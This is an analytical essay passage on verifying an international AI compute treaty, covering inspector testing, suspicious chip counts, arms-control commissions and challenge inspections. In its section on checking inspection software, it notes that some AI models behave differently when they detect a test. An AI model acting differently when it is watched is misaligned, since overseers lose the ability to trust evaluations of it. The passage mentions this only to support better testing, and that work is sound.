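Testing whether inspectors recognise a doctored seal or a rerouted cable requires a real change at the site, which the host would have to allow. Friendly staff might then warn the inspectors. A host caught in a real violation might also claim that it was a test. Headquarters could give both governments a digital fingerprint of each test plan in advance, so that the host could not pass off a violation as a test unless it matched a registered plan.

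Without such tests, a low number of findings is hard to interpret. In 2026 the NRC changed its inspection programme, partly because some inspections took a lot of work and found very little. It also pointed to long-term improvements in plant performance. Plants will still have at least two resident inspectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, but NRC staff had estimated that the proposals would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. The NRC may be right that the plants are safer. But inspectors who had become careless would also find very little, so an AI inspectorate should test its inspectors before it cuts inspections for finding little.

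Mock attacks on nuclear plants test guards in a similar way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the NRC for deciding to phase out the mock attacks it leads itself, and sees this as part of growing political interference. If a government puts pressure on the whole inspectorate, rotating individual inspectors will not help. Outside reviewers might notice the pressure if the inspectorate's managers can't choose them, edit their report or keep it secret.

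If an inspectorate could use only two of these safeguards, back-checks and planted errors would probably be the best choice, because they measure how well inspectors work. The others make failures less likely, but managers may not be able to tell whether they have worked.

### Checking the inspectors' software

Inspectors would rely on AI tools to sort logs, translate documents and decide which jobs to examine more closely. Like people, these tools may miss an unfamiliar violation, and a host may learn what kinds of records they tend to pass. The company that built a tool may also have an interest in the result.

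The inspectorate can check inspection software the same way it checks human inspectors, by planting known violations among ordinary records and counting how many the software flags. It should use new examples each time so that neither the developer nor the host can prepare for them. The examples should look like real work, because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Using two tools from different developers helps if they make different mistakes, but they may have been trained on similar data and miss the same violations.

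People also have to check some of the jobs the software clears. Suppose inspectors at a laboratory fully investigate one randomly chosen cleared job every day. If one cleared job in 100 contains a violation, they have a 97% chance of selecting at least one such job within a year. At eight hours per job, these checks would require fewer than two extra inspectors per laboratory. Inspectors should reach their own conclusion before they see the software's explanation, because a tired inspector may accept a plausible explanation and stop looking.

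## Acting on suspicious findings

Suppose a spot-check team opens 40 racks at the example data centre. The host's inventory lists 2,880 chips in them, but the inspectors count only 2,840. The 40 missing chips would need 79 years to perform 10^26 operations, so by themselves they hardly threaten a treaty with that limit. But the team picked its racks at random, and if the other racks are missing chips at the same rate, about 1,400 are missing across the site. That many could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two years, or 10^24 in about eight days.

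The pattern of missing chips matters as much as the number. Forty chips missing from one rack suggest a large repair, while one missing from each of 40 racks suggests that somebody has been removing them across the site. Routine repairs would not explain the second pattern. With 14 failures a day and a two-day wait for replacements, about 28 places would be empty in the whole building, and roughly one of those empty places would be in any group of 40 racks.

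### From a miscount to an accusation

The inspectors' first report should state what they know and leave out the host's motives. The treaty can then set a next step and a deadline for each kind of finding. The deadlines below are illustrative and suit a limit of 10^26 operations, but they would be far too slow for a limit of 10^24.

| Finding | Example | Next step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical mismatch | The chips are on site but listed under the wrong racks | Both sides correct and sign the inventory | Before the team leaves |
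| Unexplained anomaly | Nobody can locate the chips | The host explains; inspectors seal the area and count more racks | 72 hours for the explanation, two weeks for the count |
| Refusal of access | The host won't open the room where it says the chips are | The host offers other evidence, or the team reports a refusal to all parties | 12 hours for the evidence, 24 more for the report |
| Evidence of a violation | A missing chip turns up at an undeclared site | Inspectors report to all parties, the joint commission meets and governments decide | 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days |

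In the example, the host finds 24 of the chips that evening in the locked store for failed parts. A technician had logged them under the wrong racks. The host says it sent the other 16 to a declared repair centre, but the centre has no record of them.

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous finding like this, from mild to severe. The mildest is to ask for clarification, which has just failed. The second is a focused investigation, with more sampling and more analysts. Ten pairs of inspectors with scanners could recount the whole site in two weeks. The IAEA often runs similar investigations at nuclear plants, although they are slow and costly. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost gives hosts a reason to keep good records.

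The third response is to use methods the treaty normally rules out, such as letting inspectors read the host's code. The fourth is a precautionary pause, in which the host switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A pause would cost about $1.7 million a day for the whole site, or $24,000 a day for a row of 20 racks. It would not stop the 16 missing chips, which could be running somewhere else.

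The last response is a partial penalty, which stops a host from building a serious violation out of many small ambiguous ones. The host might have to switch off ten chips for every one it can't find. With 16 chips missing, that would cost the host about $2,600 a day, which an honest host could afford until it found them.

A refusal needs different treatment, because the inspectors may never learn what they were kept from seeing. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the inspecting side doesn't have to prove that the host was hiding chips.

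### The INF and New START commissions

Under American and Russian arms treaties, each government decided for itself whether the other was complying, with no outside judge, and the two could argue their disputes in a joint commission. Most of the questions were technical, and the commissions could settle them with an explanation or a change of procedure, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019).

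The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission worked well at first. It met in confidence, though it could publish the results, and its agreement of December 1989 covered everything from inspection equipment to inspectors' meals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official history. One of its American members led the experts who settled the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk. But the commission's November 2016 meeting was its first since 2003, according to Tabirian (2016), in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*.

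That meeting was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed tests of sea-launched ones from a fixed launcher on land. The United States believed Russia had tested one missile to a banned range from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher. Russia apparently replied that they were two different missiles.

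Washington first raised the matter in 2013 and made it public in 2014, but it did not name the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the violation until a year after that. The commission made no progress at its 2016 meeting and met again in December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. A year later, Russia said it would not let Americans inspect the missile (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018). The treaty ended in August 2019.

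Podvig and Woolf blame politics, but also the two sides' failure to agree on the facts and the years they spent arguing outside the commission. They contrast this with the dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence because of where it stood and which way it faced. Both sides knew what they were arguing about, but the Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle the radar until 1989, six years after the United States raised the issue.

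New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Its best-known dispute was about the wording of Russia's right to "confirm the results of the conversion" of missile tubes on US Trident submarines. The United States had altered some of the tubes and stopped counting them towards the treaty's limit, but Russia objected that the change was reversible. *New START controversies* (2018), a post on Podvig's website, concludes that Russia probably had a point, since the United States did not seem to deny that it could restore the tubes.

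The commission did not settle the matter. According to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, it could not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. In late 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty, *New START's Uncertain Future*, a Deep Cuts Commission paper, still listed American conversions among the issues Russia would want to pursue if the treaty came back into full force.

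A compute treaty could easily produce the same argument, for example over chips that a host says it has permanently disabled. The treaty should define who has to be convinced and by what test. Its commission should meet regularly even when nothing is wrong, and within a week if either side asks. An emergency meeting should start with a joint statement of facts, such as the serial numbers of the 16 missing chips and who last saw them.

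### Challenge inspections of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than a commission by letting any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not (*Article IX*). The member should normally ask for an explanation first, which the other state must give within ten days, but it isn't required to ask.

The accuser sends its request to the director-general of the OPCW and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. It must explain its concern and provide the information behind it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council later decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it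 can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

The convention's annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable and bars citizens of the two countries from the inspection team.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
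| Within 36 hours of landing | The team reaches the perimeter and begins watching the exits |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The team enters the site |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection itself, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | Preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host sees a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report, which goes to every member |

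A host may thus have five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry, though most declared plants must admit them sooner. In five days the example data centre could perform 4 × 10^25 operations. The rules also let people and private cars leave without a search, so 40 AI chips could leave in ten suitcases. A compute treaty would need quicker entry and the right to search bags.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have done so in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. States have preferred to ask the OPCW for special missions, for example to Syria, Ukraine and Britain. By May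 2025, 51 of the 193 members had also neglected to tell the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country.

In the current test case, the OPCW's Executive Council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons such as chlorine in the country's civil war (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*). Sudan itself sits on the council until May 2027. On 23 November the director-general said that some members had asked for explanations under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) makes clear that only member states, not the OPCW's staff, can open an investigation.

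The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. States have reasons not to request one. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear its rival, and it may also have had to reveal how it knew where to look.

### Using secret intelligence

A government that explains a suspicion based on satellite images shows the host what the satellite can see, and if the suspicion came from an engineer, the host may identify that person. But if the government says nothing, the host can say that nobody has shown it any evidence, as Russia did over the 9M729 missile. The United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia.

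The simplest way around this is to let the inspecting side make some visits without giving a reason. INF inspectors could choose any listed site for a short-notice visit, so intelligence could guide the choice without anyone saying so. If only two of 20 visits a year follow a tip, the host learns little from any one visit.

This works less well for undeclared sites. A host knows where its own hidden chips are, so when inspectors arrive, it learns that something gave the site away, though not what. A small quota of unexplained visits, perhaps five a year, would still protect a source better than a formal accusation. The host would worry that the rival would use all five to look around military bases, so managed access would have to apply.

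For a larger site, the inspecting side might be able to establish the same facts from evidence it can publish, such as commercial satellite images or electricity records. That would not help with the missing chips, because forty of them use about 72 kilowatts, far too little to stand out.

A third option is to show the secret evidence to a few people from other countries whom both sides accept, and let them say only whether the request for a visit is reasonable. They would see only what the accuser chose to show them, and they might not recognise a forgery. Their approval should therefore be enough to justify a visit but never to establish a violation.

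### Inspections that no state has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings of computing activity automatically trigger inspections, which would bypass what they call the "state-accusation bottleneck". They leave open how to set the triggers, which is the hardest part.

The earlier estimate of staff numbers covered 220 data centres. If the instruments wrongly flag 1% of these each week, they will trigger about 114 needless inspections a year, almost three times the 40 spot checks in that estimate. Requiring two independent warning signs, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would cut this to about one a year. But if each sign appears in 80% of real violations, both will appear in only 64%. The signs may also not be independent, since a heatwave can disturb power and temperature readings together.

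Some errors would repeatedly affect the same honest host. Baker and colleagues explain that an inspecting side may assume that chips run very efficiently, so that a host can't hide work by understating their output. A host with less efficient software then can't account for all the computing its chips are assumed to have done. They suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice, and perhaps helping the host to reach it.

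Hosts and rivals could also game the triggers. A host that knows the threshold can stay just below it, or it can set off harmless alarms until everyone stops taking them seriously. It might set off an alarm at one site to keep inspectors away from another. A rival could tamper with a meter to get its inspectors into a laboratory it wants to see.

An alarm could first trigger an automatic request to the host for an explanation, with inspectors visiting only if no good answer arrives within 72 hours. They would then see only what they need to resolve that alarm. Small anomalies could count cumulatively over a year, and random visits would continue whatever the instruments showed.

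With these changes the proposal is worth adopting, though its benefits depend on who the parties are. In a treaty with many members, it would help against a violator with a powerful protector. The United States and China would have less trouble accusing each other. For example, the Reagan administration publicised the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because, as Podvig and Woolf note, the accusation helped it defend its own missile defence programme. For two rivals, the main advantage is that an automatic visit involves no accusation, so it is less likely to start a crisis. States would still need the right to demand inspections, because a hidden cluster without instruments would not trigger an automatic visit.

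### Officials who explain the evidence away

However an inspection starts, somebody has to decide what its results mean. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes this its main objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence. The essay, from a project called Algorism, was drafted by its author with AI systems. It argues that an official has to judge whether an anomaly is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. It also points out that in Plan A's own failure scenarios the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or a leader decides to go ahead anyway.

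Plan A's defenders could answer that its incentives make cheating unprofitable. The essay agrees about deliberate cheating but says incentives can't stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them.

Two governments can agree to overlook something that their inspectors could plainly see. In 2007 Russia tested a missile with several warheads that was essentially an existing single-warhead model. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have violated the 1991 START treaty. The United States apparently chose not to object, and the treaty's commission agreed that a red box on the new missile's container would be enough to tell the two apart. Podvig and Woolf present this as useful flexibility, and it did keep the treaty alive.

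The essay's remedy is a code of conduct for leaders that starts with telling the truth even when the consequences are bad. This seems weak, because officials who explain away an alarm often believe their own explanation. Rules that make it harder to quietly explain away an alarm look more promising.

One such rule is a fixed threshold. Daley's model agreement has the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. For example, the commission might have to meet whenever more than 15 chips at a site have been missing for a week. The 16 chips in the example would then trigger a meeting, and officials could not dismiss them as too few to discuss. A host could avoid the threshold by keeping each loss to 15 chips, so the treaty would also need a limit on the yearly total.

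Published reports make it harder to stay silent about suspicious findings. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) had to certify that Russia was complying or discuss its non-compliance in detail, and to list any weapon-conversion methods that remained ambiguous. An official who wanted to ignore a problem would have had to sign a misleading statement. But publicity can make it embarrassing for the host to admit a mistake, so a compute treaty might keep a finding confidential for the first 30 days.

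Dissenting opinions should be attached to the main report. If nine inspectors accept the host's explanation about the repair centre and one doesn't, the governments should read the dissenter's reasons in full. Governments may give too much weight to a lone dissenter, especially one who tells them what they want to hear, but they can at least compare the arguments.

The last rule is to send reports directly to all parties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member, along with the comments of the accuser and the accused, so no single government can suppress it. A treaty between two countries lacks this protection, because both may prefer to keep a report quiet to avoid a quarrel. Sending the reports to a few observer states and to a committee of each country's legislature would partly replace this protection.

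Together these rules could oblige each government to state in writing, within 30 days, whether it thinks the host has violated the treaty and what it will do. It might accept the host's explanation, demand that the host give up some chips, relax its own limits to match, or leave the treaty. No rule can ensure that it chooses well or follows through. The United States publicly declared Russia in violation of the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not give notice of withdrawal until about four and a half years later.
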